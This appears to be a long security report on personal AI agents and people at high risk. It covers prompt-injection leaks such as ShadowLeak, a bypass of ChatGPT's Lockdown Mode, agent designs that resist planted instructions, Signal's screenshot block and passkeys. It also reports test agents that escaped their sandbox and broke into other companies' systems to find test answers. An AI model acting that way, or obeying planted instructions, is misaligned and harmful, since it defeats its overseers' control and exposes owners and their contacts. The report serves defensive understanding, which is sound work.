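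Google's threat reports offer the most direct evidence about state-backed groups. In February, Google (2026) wrote that it had seen no "direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products" by advanced persistent threat actors (skilled groups that are often state-backed), though that statement is now ten months old. Such groups were already using Gemini to research their targets. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* notes that a flaw disclosed the month before Google's statement had allowed data theft from Gemini through calendar invitations, so at least one way to attack Gemini had existed.

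By May, criminals were attacking the software around AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access* (2026) describes malicious OpenClaw add-ons, which it calls opportunistic. The criminal group TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several developer tools, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models. The group used its access to steal login keys, which its ransomware and extortion partners then exploited.

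The same report covers PromptSpy, Android malware that uses Gemini to work out where to tap on a victim's screen. It can also record a PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later. This is close to having a hostile agent on the phone, but the malware uses the attackers' own connection to Gemini, so the victim doesn't need to have an assistant.

Google's September report described real cases of prompt injection. According to SecurityBrief Asia, attackers who distributed malicious code packages tried to influence the AI coding assistants and security scanners that might examine the code. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. These findings make targeted attacks on personal agents plausible but don't show that any have happened.

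### Few attacks, or attacks nobody sees

One explanation for the lack of cases is that such attacks are rare, since false invitations and SIM swaps still work. Attackers using an agent would need to know that the victim has one and get past its defences. The vendor might also fix the flaw before they could use it. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak.

The other explanation is that victims cannot see the attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that planted instructions may work without input from the user. Unlike spyware, a hijacked agent may leave no foreign software behind, because it is the owner's program using permissions the owner granted. Any evidence may be split among several parties.

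| Who might notice | What they can examine | What they may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | The agent's answers and visible actions | Text the agent read but did not mention |
| The email provider | The hostile email | What another company's agent did after reading it |
| The AI company | The agent's input and actions, if it keeps them | Whether the owner wanted those actions |
| An outside investigator | Whatever the others hand over | Any record they deleted or withheld |

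A company that runs both the mailbox and the assistant, as Microsoft and Google do, can most easily connect an email with what the assistant did next. When an OpenClaw owner uses one company's email and another's model, perhaps nobody ever compares the emails with the assistant's actions.

Whether the lack of publicly known cases is good evidence that few attacks have happened depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If there had been 50 victims and each case independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of them would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With a 1% chance, it would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. Nobody seems to have measured how often such attacks become public.

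The chance that an attack becomes public is probably much higher for mass fraud than for espionage. Thousands of victims who had lost money would complain to banks and employers, and some would trace the loss to an assistant. A spy who reads one official's mail has good reason to keep it secret. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread, successful abuse of personal AI assistants, but weak evidence against a small number of targeted attacks.

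Attacks also take time to discover, as the spyware on Kontić's phone did. An attack on someone's agent this autumn might not become public until well into 2027, if at all.

BeyondMachines' advice to delete strange messages could make an attack even less likely to be discovered, because the deleted email may be the only copy of the planted instructions. Someone who suspects an attack should first save a copy of the email where the agent cannot reach it.

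## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and agents built with fewer powers

The owner of a hijacked agent may never notice the attack, so people at risk need limits that work even when an attack goes undetected. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI announced such limits for ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company recommends the mode to a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most people don't need it.

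At first, only organisations with certain business, education and healthcare plans could use Lockdown Mode, but OpenAI extended it to personal accounts on 4 June. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* says these include free accounts, so a freelance reporter or an activist can use it without an employer's plan. Willison (2026) quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who recommended the mode to people at elevated risk "due to who they are, what they work on" or the data they handle.

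### What the mode turns off

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the company's help page for the setting, lists the current restrictions.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT sees only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Agent Mode, which carries out tasks for the user | Off |
| Deep Research, which writes long reports from many sources | Off |
| Live connections to outside services, and changes made through them | Blocked on personal accounts where they conflict with the mode's protections |
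| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot fetch files to analyse, but users can upload them |

Most of these features can make ChatGPT contact a server outside OpenAI's control. Even opening a web page can leak data, because the page's address can contain it. If ChatGPT reads a stored copy instead, no request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode thus removes the ability to send data out, which is the third part of Willison's lethal trifecta.

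ChatGPT may still have access to private data in Lockdown Mode. When the mode became available to personal accounts in June, Help Net Security reported that those accounts could still use connectors that work from data already copied to OpenAI.

Lockdown Mode turns off Agent Mode and blocks most outside connections, so ChatGPT can hardly act as a personal agent. An executive can ask it to improve a letter but not to deal with the morning's email, and a reporter covering breaking news may get day-old search results.

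Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, so they could discuss confidential documents in locked chats and do public research in unlocked ones. However, the mode does not change how ChatGPT's memory works, so notes from a locked chat might be available in an unlocked one. Anyone who divides their work this way should probably turn memory off.

OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for features whose dangers the industry has not yet fully dealt with. They appear in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. For example, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label and an explanation of the risks. The labels help people decide whether to use a feature, but they don't block anything. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it considers the feature safe enough for general use.

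### ShadowLeak

OpenAI wants to prevent the kind of leak that ShadowLeak allowed. ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research that the security company Radware found and named in 2025. Deep Research could search a user's Gmail as well as the web, so a stranger could plant instructions for it in an email. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, the user only had to ask for a report on their inbox. The agent then read the hostile email and sent private details to the attacker's server in a web address.

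The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and knew of no real attacks. OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* (2026) explains that the fix for ShadowLeak let ChatGPT open web addresses only as it had received them, with nothing added. This stopped the attack, but Radware soon found a variation that still worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Radware told OpenAI about the new flaw in September and that OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

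Lockdown Mode would have stopped ShadowLeak more thoroughly. It turns off Deep Research and prevents ordinary browsing from making live requests. Even if an attacker found another way to put private data into a web address, ordinary browsing wouldn't contact the server at that address.

### Why a block is stronger than a refusal

OpenAI also trains its models to resist planted instructions. But whether a model refuses depends on how it interprets a particular text, so an attacker can keep trying different cover stories. Software that blocks a network request does so regardless of what the text says or how many times the attacker tries.

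Willison approves of the mode because its limits do not depend on the judgement of an AI system, which a sufficiently devious attacker might also fool. He adds that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the problem with image recognition, where researchers have tried for more than a decade to stop small changes to a picture from fooling a model but have not fully succeeded. They therefore think it is more promising to make the whole system secure even if its language model remains vulnerable.

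A deterministic control still protects only the routes it covers. On 5 November 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw that let data leave ChatGPT while Lockdown Mode was on. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) traces the flaw to the feature that previews web pages inside a chat. Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, points out that OpenAI's list of restricted features did not include previews. ChatGPT gained previews in February, the same month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode.

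In Check Point's demonstration, chat messages leaked from one desktop app without the victim noticing. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and Check Point confirmed that its method no longer worked. The published accounts mention no attacks on customers but don't establish how long the flaw had existed.

Check Point had found a similar gap earlier in the year. ChatGPT runs data-analysis code in an environment that, according to its documentation, had no direct internet access, but the researchers got data out. OpenAI finished fixing this in February. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot's code interpreter had been wrong in much the same way.

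These flaws are a reason to build the controls differently, not to rely on the model's refusals. If engineers list the features to block, they have to remember to check the list every time they add a feature. Blocking all outside connections except a few allowed ones avoids this problem because new features start out blocked, but it works only if all of the application's traffic goes through the same control.

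### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

Instructions planted in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's answers. For example, an executive who uploads a contract from the other side could get a summary that leaves out an important clause. No data would have leaked, but the executive might sign the contract without knowing about the clause. Users still have to read the original document for decisions like this.

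The mode also does little against someone who gets into the account. An intruder could presumably read old conversations and turn the mode off, as the owner can. OpenAI introduced a separate account control called Active Sessions at about the time it extended Lockdown Mode, according to *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026). In late October, Parameter Labs described a flaw, now fixed, that could give an attacker control of a ChatGPT account without the password if its owner opened a shared conversation.

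The mode also doesn't address legal demands. It limits where ChatGPT can send data but doesn't make OpenAI keep less of it, so a warrant for a reporter's conversations would probably produce the same records whether the mode was on or off. The mode doesn't change whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models either, which users have to control separately.

Codex keeps whatever network access its user has given it. A technically minded activist who turns on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and then has Codex sort a folder of confidential files may therefore have much less protection than they expect.

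At work, the protection depends partly on the administrator, who can allow particular apps and particular actions within them. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow apps they don't trust, and warns against letting even a trusted app make changes that an attacker might see, such as adding text to a document that outsiders can open. Letting ChatGPT only read data in a trusted app is less risky, but planted instructions could then make it look for more private data. An executive whose company has turned on Lockdown Mode should ask which apps it still allows.

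ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is different from Apple's Lockdown Mode, which restricts a phone, and Google's Advanced Protection Program, which protects an account. People who use an assistant from Google, Microsoft, Apple or Anthropic can check its settings for the same features, which may have different names. The important ones are a block on live requests to outside servers and a block on sending or posting, both enforced by ordinary software.

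### An email assistant with a fixed plan

Lockdown Mode protects users mostly by removing what makes ChatGPT an agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues look for ways to make agents safer while keeping them more useful. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. One of their examples is an assistant that can search a user's email and calendar, answer messages and tell regular collaborators about a holiday.

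One design, called plan-then-execute, has the agent choose its actions before it reads any mail. If the user wants to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then write one email to the boss's address. The surrounding software allows only those two actions. Instructions planted in a calendar entry could change the email's text, but they could not add another action or change the recipient.

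This design would have prevented the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, because a plan for writing an out-of-office reply does not include writing to the chief executive. It helps much less when the user asks the agent to answer a stranger's question using information in the mailbox. That plan already includes searching the mailbox and replying to the stranger, and planted instructions could influence both what the agent looks up and what it writes.

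Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness this way, since a stranger's message should rarely determine which actions it takes. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) shows where a fixed plan can fail. Suppose the user asks the agent to book a place that a friend recommended by email, but the friend put the details in a linked document. An agent without permission to open documents cannot finish the task, and granting that permission halfway through because of what an email says would weaken the protection.

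### Separating the reader from the tools

Another design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two language models. One takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees text from outside. The other reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries the results between them.

For example, the reading model might find an email address in a message. The software stores the address under a label. The model with the tools can then tell the software to email that label without seeing the address, so a stranger's words never reach the model that can act on them.

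The reading model is still vulnerable to prompt injection. If it drafts a reply, planted instructions could make it include private information it received for the task, or a misleading request to a colleague. The other model would send the draft without reading it. A person could check the draft first, or the developers could give the reading model only the message it has to answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues again expect little loss for most uses. But the user could not ask the assistant to do whatever the morning's emails require, because the model with the tools would not have that information. Handling such requests may be a busy executive's main reason for having an assistant.

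Developers can also restrict what the reading model can return. In one example, a separate model examines each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause the model to misclassify it, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files.

This would suit a reporter who receives a hundred tips a day. A separate model could read each tip and give it one of five fixed labels, and ordinary software could sort the tips by label. A hostile tip might end up under "health" instead of "corruption", but it could not make the system reveal who had sent the others. The reporter would get no written summaries, because a summary is free text and could contain a lie or further instructions.

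### Workflows that engineers test in advance

In these designs, the agent may still have to make a plan for each request within seconds or minutes. Geambasu and colleagues argue that planning this way skips the work that made ordinary software fairly reliable, such as careful design, testing, simulated attacks and gradual release. They propose doing this work once for each kind of task and sharing the result, which they call a workflow, with many users.

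A team of AI agents would build and test each workflow, and human experts would check it where necessary. The finished workflow would go into a shared store. When a user asked for something, their agent would look for a suitable workflow and run it instead of improvising.

The paper's main example is a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in a recent email. An ordinary agent would search the inbox while it had access to a booking tool and many others, and it might find an email from the wrong Bob or a hostile message. A more carefully designed workflow would add a booking button to emails that recommend a place to stay, but only for websites on a trusted list. Nothing would happen until the user clicked the button. Planted instructions might make a button appear where it didn't belong, but they could not transfer money or forward the inbox.

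This approach is safer but less flexible. If the store has no workflow for a request, the user has to wait for one or go without. The agent could improvise instead, but then the user would have no more protection than before. Combining several workflows would allow more complicated tasks, but people may not have tested that combination. Someone also has to update the workflows whenever the services they use change.

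The shared store would itself attract attackers. Geambasu and colleagues mention malicious workflows, fakes that imitate trusted workflows, and leaks that reveal what users have asked for. ClawHub has already had malicious add-ons. A leak of requests could be especially serious for an activist, since even the type of task might reveal their plans.

The proposal has not yet shown that AI can build sufficiently safe workflows or that enough people would reuse them to justify the cost. Hotel bookings are a promising case because millions of people make them. Fewer people need to compare leaked contracts or arrange a meeting with a frightened source, so the people at greatest risk might wait longest for suitable workflows.

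### Asking the owner first

A simpler safeguard is to have the agent ask its owner before it does anything consequential. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this suits an email assistant fairly well, because people who have asked for an email will usually be willing to check it. Checking is easy on a desktop computer, where they can read the whole message, and harder when they are talking to the assistant through a watch.

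The check matters for messages to colleagues too, even though these do not send data outside the organisation. A false message sent in an executive's name could persuade a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security warning. If the agent can write to anyone without asking, it should probably be only the owner.

Approval works best when requests are rare and the owner can tell good requests from bad ones. The owner may spot a wrong recipient but miss that a sentence in the message came from a confidential file. Software that showed where each part of a draft came from would make checking easier.

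Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, but they do not measure how often. Anthropic did measure this in its experiment with coding agents, but the results do not establish that habit was why so few testers refused the dangerous command, since some may not have understood it. Emails are easier to understand than commands, but someone who has approved forty harmless messages that day could still approve the next one without reading it.

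According to Willison, Anthropic has made auto mode, in which software approves commands, the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. Auto mode did much better than the testers but would still have let some of the dangerous commands through. An agent without permission to run those commands could not have run any of them.

With a fixed plan, developers could also have the owner approve the list of actions before the agent reads any outside text, so planted instructions could not have influenced the list. The owner would get one request per task instead of one per action, but would still need to check the final text of anything the agent sends. The booking button removes the request altogether, because the owner starts the action.

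Lockdown Mode also depends on the user's judgement if they can turn it off for a single chat. A reporter on deadline may turn it off to read a live web page, which removes the protection just when a stranger's text could do harm. On a workplace account, an administrator can assign the mode to the reporter, and only a workspace owner can then turn it off.

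## Whether people at risk should use personal agents

An agent with fewer powers is safer but does less, and a small group of activists facing a government may need more help than most. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which supports dissidents under authoritarian rule, argues that such groups need agents. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, objects to agents that can read everything on a person's phone or computer.

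### The case for use

In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, a Journal of Democracy article, Gladstein (2026) describes how HRF changed the focus of its AI programme. Until January 2026, the programme mainly investigated how dictators used AI. When OpenClaw became popular, HRF decided it could achieve more by helping activists use agents themselves. It set up an in-person course called Agent Camp with a company called Finite, and in June it gave dissidents at the Oslo Freedom Forum several hours to try the tools.

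Most of the work Gladstein describes is office work, such as research, planning, surveys, financial reports, travel bookings and contacting people. Activists without technical training can also have an agent build a website or an app. Gladstein says projects that used to cost $10,000 or $100,000 now cost $10 or $100 and take hours instead of weeks.

Authoritarian governments can already hire publicists, designers and investigators, while dissident groups usually have none of these. Gladstein therefore expects agents to add only a little to a government's power but a lot to a small group's. The estimate for governments seems too low, given the Chinese office that used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. But those investigations didn't depend on the targets using AI, so an activist who avoids agents can still be investigated and also loses the agents' help.

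There is little evidence for the benefits. Gladstein names no organisation whose work an agent has improved and gives no measured results. The most detailed example is a hypothetical pro-democracy group in Turkey with twenty employees. HRF helped build the tool that the article recommends. The savings are plausible for a website but less so for a campaign strategy.

Gladstein's main security advice is to choose a model only after deciding which information needs to be private. HRF's app offers commercial models, whose makers can read everything the activist types. It also offers a "private" model that runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the company running the machine. Gladstein compares the choice to deciding what to put in an email and what to send on Signal.

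This advice covers surveillance by AI companies and the governments that can pressure them, but not prompt injection, which works just as well on a model whose operator can't see the conversation. Earlier, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 6* gave a broader warning that a badly secured installation could expose the whole computer.

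### Signal's objection

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt the messages. Someone who intercepts a message or breaks into Signal's servers can't read it. But the recipient's device has to display the message as ordinary text, so an agent that can read the screen can read the message.

Signal first had to deal with this problem because of Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores it in a searchable database. Someone who forgot the name of a restaurant a friend had mentioned could ask Recall to find the conversation. Recall collects the kind of information an agent could use, though it is not an agent itself. Microsoft withdrew the feature after heavy criticism and brought it back in 2025 with changes.

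Signal responded to Microsoft's Recall on 21 May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Microsoft gave app developers no setting for keeping their apps out of Recall, although it had already excluded private browsing windows. Signal therefore used a Windows function meant to stop people from copying films. The block can interfere with software that reads the screen aloud for blind people, so users can turn it off after a warning.

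Microsoft had by then made Recall optional and put it behind a fingerprint or face check. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at a hackers' conference in December 2025, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, and its vice president of strategy, Udbhav Tiwari, argued that this wasn't enough. Tiwari said the protection worked well on a locked computer, but malware could still copy the database once the owner had logged in, according to the transcript in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*. The infostealer that took an OpenClaw owner's memory files shows that criminals already collect this kind of material.

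On 20 November 2026, Signal extended the block to phones. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) writes that the new assistants in Apple's and Google's operating systems capture what is on the screen, and that Signal can't control where the text goes after that. Signal now prevents screenshots on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Klosowski (2026) calls this "a useful new barrier" and notes that users only have to update the app.

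Whittaker acknowledges that the block is incomplete, because an agent might find messages in files on the device. Signal also couldn't offer the block on Macs without making the app much worse to use. Signal wants operating systems to keep agents out of an app unless the app's developer has agreed to let them in. Since October, Apple has let device owners do part of this with a setting that Klosowski (2026) describes in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*.

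Tests of Muse, Meta's assistant, support Signal's concern. Reuters ran them with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Muse reached Signal text through device permissions* (2026). On an Android phone, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages from notifications, without any connection to Signal. The same requests failed on an iPhone. *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Muse could also read Signal messages on Macs, but Apple has since restricted the permission involved.

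*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta employees had already complained in internal posts about Muse reading Signal chats and posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents and said that Muse can use other apps only through permissions its users explicitly grant. That may be true, but someone who lets an assistant read notifications to keep track of deliveries may not realize that it can also read a source's messages. Blocking screenshots doesn't stop an agent from reading notifications, so Signal users with such an agent should also turn off message text in notifications.

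Smalley (2026) writes in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* that Muse reportedly "broke into" Signal conversations, but the tests didn't show that it had broken the encryption. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* quotes Whittaker calling an agent with access to Signal "a kind of a backdoor". The term is right about the effect but a little misleading about the cause, because a backdoor usually lets an outsider in without the user's knowledge, whereas an agent's owner has often granted the access, perhaps without understanding what it leads to.

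### Agents that exceed their remit

Signal's objection would apply even to an agent that did only what its owner wanted. Privacy International, a British campaign group, is also concerned about agents that do things their owners didn't ask for. Its *When AI agents act outside their remit* discusses an incident in July 2026 involving agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks. Without being told to, the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies to look for answers to the test.

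These agents were working on hacking problems, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an email assistant would misbehave. But it does show that an agent may look for a way to reach its goal that its developer hasn't foreseen. An assistant told to find a missing phone number might search a confidential chat because the number is there. This could happen even if the owner had set no trap, made no obvious mistake, and told the assistant to respect privacy.

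Privacy International also asks who should be accountable. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime if the person knows it is unauthorised, which is hard to apply when an agent found the way in by itself. Data protection law is clearer for organisations. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, states that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal information. If a charity's agent reveals a witness's address, the charity can't simply blame the software. The witness has someone to complain to, but the address has still been exposed.

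### Useful work without access to contacts

Whittaker and Gladstein disagree most about what agents need to be useful. In the December talk, Whittaker said that an agent becomes more capable as it gets more data, and that restricting it to a single app makes it much less useful than the advertised robot butler. Having to ask permission at every step has a similar effect, since booking one trip might take hundreds of steps. On this view, the restrictions that would make an agent safe also remove most of its usefulness.

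Gladstein's own examples suggest that this is only partly true, because the tasks need very different kinds of access.

| Task | What the agent needs | Who could be harmed by a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Build a campaign website | Text that the group will publish anyway | Hardly anyone |
| Research a law or a company | The public web | The group, if its interest in the subject is secret |
| Prepare a financial report | The group's accounts | Donors, and people the group pays |
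| Book travel | Dates, identity documents and a means of payment | The traveller and the people they plan to meet |
| Write a donor report from internal records | Meeting transcripts, staff updates and internal chats | Staff and anyone they have discussed |
| Contact people for the owner | An address book and permission to send | Everyone in the address book |

A group can have an agent do the first two tasks from a separate account, with no access to the group's mail or chats. The group can also replace donors' names with numbers before asking the agent for a financial report. These tasks could account for much of the money Gladstein expects groups to save, since designers and developers are expensive. A group that refuses to use agents at all loses this help and protects very few sources by doing so.

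For the donor report, however, Gladstein imagines an "organizational brain" that continuously receives meeting transcripts, weekly updates and messages, so that the group's leaders can ask it what the organisation has achieved. This would save days of work, but it would also put the group's plans, disagreements and contacts in one searchable place. Police who seized it would no longer need to go through twenty laptops. The group could write nearly the same report from a folder of finished projects that staff had chosen.

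Whittaker also argued that agents weren't reliable enough. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 30-step task without a mistake only about 21% of the time (0.95^30). This calculation assumes that an agent never notices and corrects an error, and agents have become much more reliable since the talk. Signal's privacy objection doesn't depend on this argument and, if anything, becomes more pressing as agents improve, because people will trust them with more.

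### Agents on one's own machine

Gladstein proposes avoiding surveillance by using models that no company can monitor. People can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, and Gladstein considers the latest ones good enough for any activist. HRF runs models that are too large for a laptop in a trusted execution environment.

Gladstein compares this to Signal's servers, which pass on messages they cannot read. The comparison is not exact, because Signal's servers never have the key to a message, whereas a model has to process the readable text, even if it does so in a protected part of the machine. The activist has to trust the chip's maker and whoever set up the software. In the November post, Whittaker writes that such methods are "not a complete solution", because the companies that provide them still decide how much privacy users get.

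Running everything at home avoids this dependence but doesn't protect against planted instructions or a police raid. As jlund points out, a local model with the right permissions could still search through someone's files and build a profile of them. Using a local agent therefore addresses the worry that an AI company might read a source's messages, but not the objection that an agent shouldn't read them at all. Gladstein doesn't distinguish activists who mainly fear a legal demand to an AI company from those who expect a raid, though a local model helps only the first group.

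### The contact who never agreed

Someone who installs an agent can weigh its benefits against the risk to their own secrets, but the people who write to that person get most of the risk and little of the benefit. Fight for the Future (2026), a US digital rights group, says that an agent "compromises anyone who contacts the person who installs it". This is a fair description of an agent that reads every chat, but an exaggeration for one that only builds websites.

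A source can't use Signal's screenshot block to keep a reporter's AI assistant from reading their messages. The setting applies only to the source's own device, according to Signal's help page *Screen Security*. If the reporter turns the block off on their device, the assistant may be able to read the source's messages, and the source gets no notice.

Large groups are especially exposed. Suppose 20 activists share a chat, and each independently has a 10% chance of using an agent that reads it. For any one member, the chance that at least one of the other 19 uses such an agent is 1 − 0.9^19, or about 86%. A member who avoids agents therefore gains very little. The group would need a shared rule that everyone follows.

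An agent may read every message its user receives without anyone deciding to share them, and it may keep a summary after the original has disappeared. People have always had to trust that a recipient wouldn't photograph a message or show it to a friend, but the recipient had to choose to do that, and the friend saw only that message. So a source who trusts a reporter's discretion hasn't necessarily agreed to trust the reporter's software.

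It seems reasonable to let people take risks with their own information but not with a source's. Reporters can say on their tips page whether an agent will read what people send, so that sources can choose another way to get in touch. Reporters may no longer be able to ask permission from everyone who wrote to them in the past, so the only option that doesn't require those people's consent is not to give the agent access to old correspondence.

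This is also the best argument for Signal's proposal to keep agents out of an app by default. Apple's setting protects only the contacts of people who know about it and use it, but a default would protect everyone else's contacts too.

### Agents as protection

An agent might also protect its owner. Attackers spent weeks deceiving Keir Giles, and an assistant reading the same messages could have pointed out that the supposed State Department official was writing from Gmail, or that nobody should send an app-specific password to a stranger. Flattery would not have swayed it, and it would have had time to look up the procedure.

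No public test appears to have measured whether such an assistant makes journalists or activists harder to deceive. The nearest results are mixed. One model in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests flagged most of the hostile emails it read, but those emails were meant to manipulate an assistant, not a person. Varonis' OpenClaw agent spotted a malicious application but not someone posing as a team lead.

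False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. Suppose a reporter gets 3,000 emails a month, one of which is a targeted deception, and the assistant has a 90% chance of catching it. If the assistant also flags 5% of the harmless emails, the reporter gets about 150 false warnings a month, and only about one warning in 170 is real. Few people would keep reading the warnings. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the reporter would get about three false warnings a month and could check them by phone.

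A protective assistant needs far fewer permissions than one that answers mail. It has to read a message and show its owner a warning, but it doesn't have to send, delete or post anything. It can even work without access to the owner's accounts, because the owner can remove any confidential details from a suspicious message and paste in the rest.

If the assistant warns that a message looks suspicious, the owner has good reason to contact the supposed sender another way. Reassurance from the assistant is much less reliable, because attackers already write emails meant to make an assistant call them legitimate, as Barracuda found in October. If a message asks for a password, a login code or access to an account, the owner should check with the sender even if the assistant doesn't flag it.

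## Which established protections still apply

Calling the supposed sender to check a message still works when the message has deceived an AI assistant. Some other old precautions help much less once an agent has access to an account. For instance, a security key protects a login, but an attacker can plant instructions in an email without logging in.

The table rates how well each of seven protections would usually keep an attacker away from a person's confidential material. "Some" means the protection stops certain versions of the attack or reduces the loss, and "little" can mean none at all. The ratings are judgements based on the known cases and on how each protection works.

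| Protection | Stolen password | Deception into granting access | Spyware | Planted instructions | Stolen agent token | Legal demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security key or passkey | Strong | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Google's Advanced Protection Program | Strong | Some | Little | Some | Some | Little |
| Apple's Lockdown Mode | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little | Some |
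| Encrypted messaging | Some | Little | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| Disappearing messages | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Separate accounts and devices | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Checking by a second channel | Little | Strong | Little | Some | Some | Little |

Most of the known victims lost control of an account or device without an agent involved. Keir Giles and the web developer Coyier granted access to someone who had deceived them, the SEC's attackers took over a phone number, and Jelena Kontić and Vladan Đokić had spyware on their phones. The evidence on planted instructions comes mostly from researchers, and Hudson Rock's report of a stolen agent token concerns one victim. People at risk therefore need the older protections whether or not they use an agent, and those who use one also need to limit what it can reach.

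### Security keys and passkeys

A security key is a small device that the owner connects to a computer or phone when logging in. A passkey does the same job with a secret stored on the owner's device and unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Both methods tie the login to the real website's address, so a fake login page can't collect anything that works on the real site. A code sent by text message lacks this protection because the owner can type it into any page.

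The best-known measurements of how well login checks stop targeted attackers are from 2018. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) covers 214 Google accounts whose owners were victims of targeted attacks, and 453 times Google asked the attacker for further proof of identity. Codes sent by text message stopped the attacker 76% of the time, and prompts on the owner's phone did so 90% of the time. One likely reason is that a prompt shows where the login is coming from and on what kind of device, so the owner may notice that something is wrong.

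These percentages apply to single checks, but attackers often faced more than one, and the successful attacks involved between one and nine. An attacker with an independent 24% chance of passing each check has about a 56% chance of passing at least one of three. Google's *New research* (2019), a summary of the study, describes criminals who charged about $750 to break into a single account and kept trying for a month or more.

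Security keys faced only two targeted attacks and stopped both, but a key that failed half the time would have had a 25% chance of doing the same. Google also reported that none of the users who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during its investigation, though it didn't say how many such users there were. The better reason to trust keys is that they check the website's address.

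Official advice has since moved in the same direction. In 2024, the NCSC's *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* recommended an authenticator app. The agency has now concluded that passkeys protect people better than traditional two-step verification, according to Wellway's *The NCSC to begin recommending use of passkeys*. In an April 2026 notice, which Wired-Gov reprinted, the NCSC tells people at high risk to turn on passkeys in WhatsApp and Signal.

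A security key would not have helped Giles, who logged in himself and then gave the access away. It doesn't restrain an agent either, because Google's Advanced Protection asks for the key when the owner signs in on a new device, and an agent usually starts work after that. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the browser's agent can use every site its user can, including those where the user is already signed in. Spyware on an unlocked phone and a thief with an agent's token also bypass the login, and a company can answer a warrant without it.

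Emailed codes are a poor substitute for a key when an agent reads the mailbox, because a flaw like SearchLeak could expose them. Even without agents, ordinary phishers in the 2018 data got past 8% of the checks that sent a code to a backup email address, and Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some of them had already broken into the backup account. Android now hides texted login codes from most apps for three hours, according to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), but this doesn't protect emailed codes.

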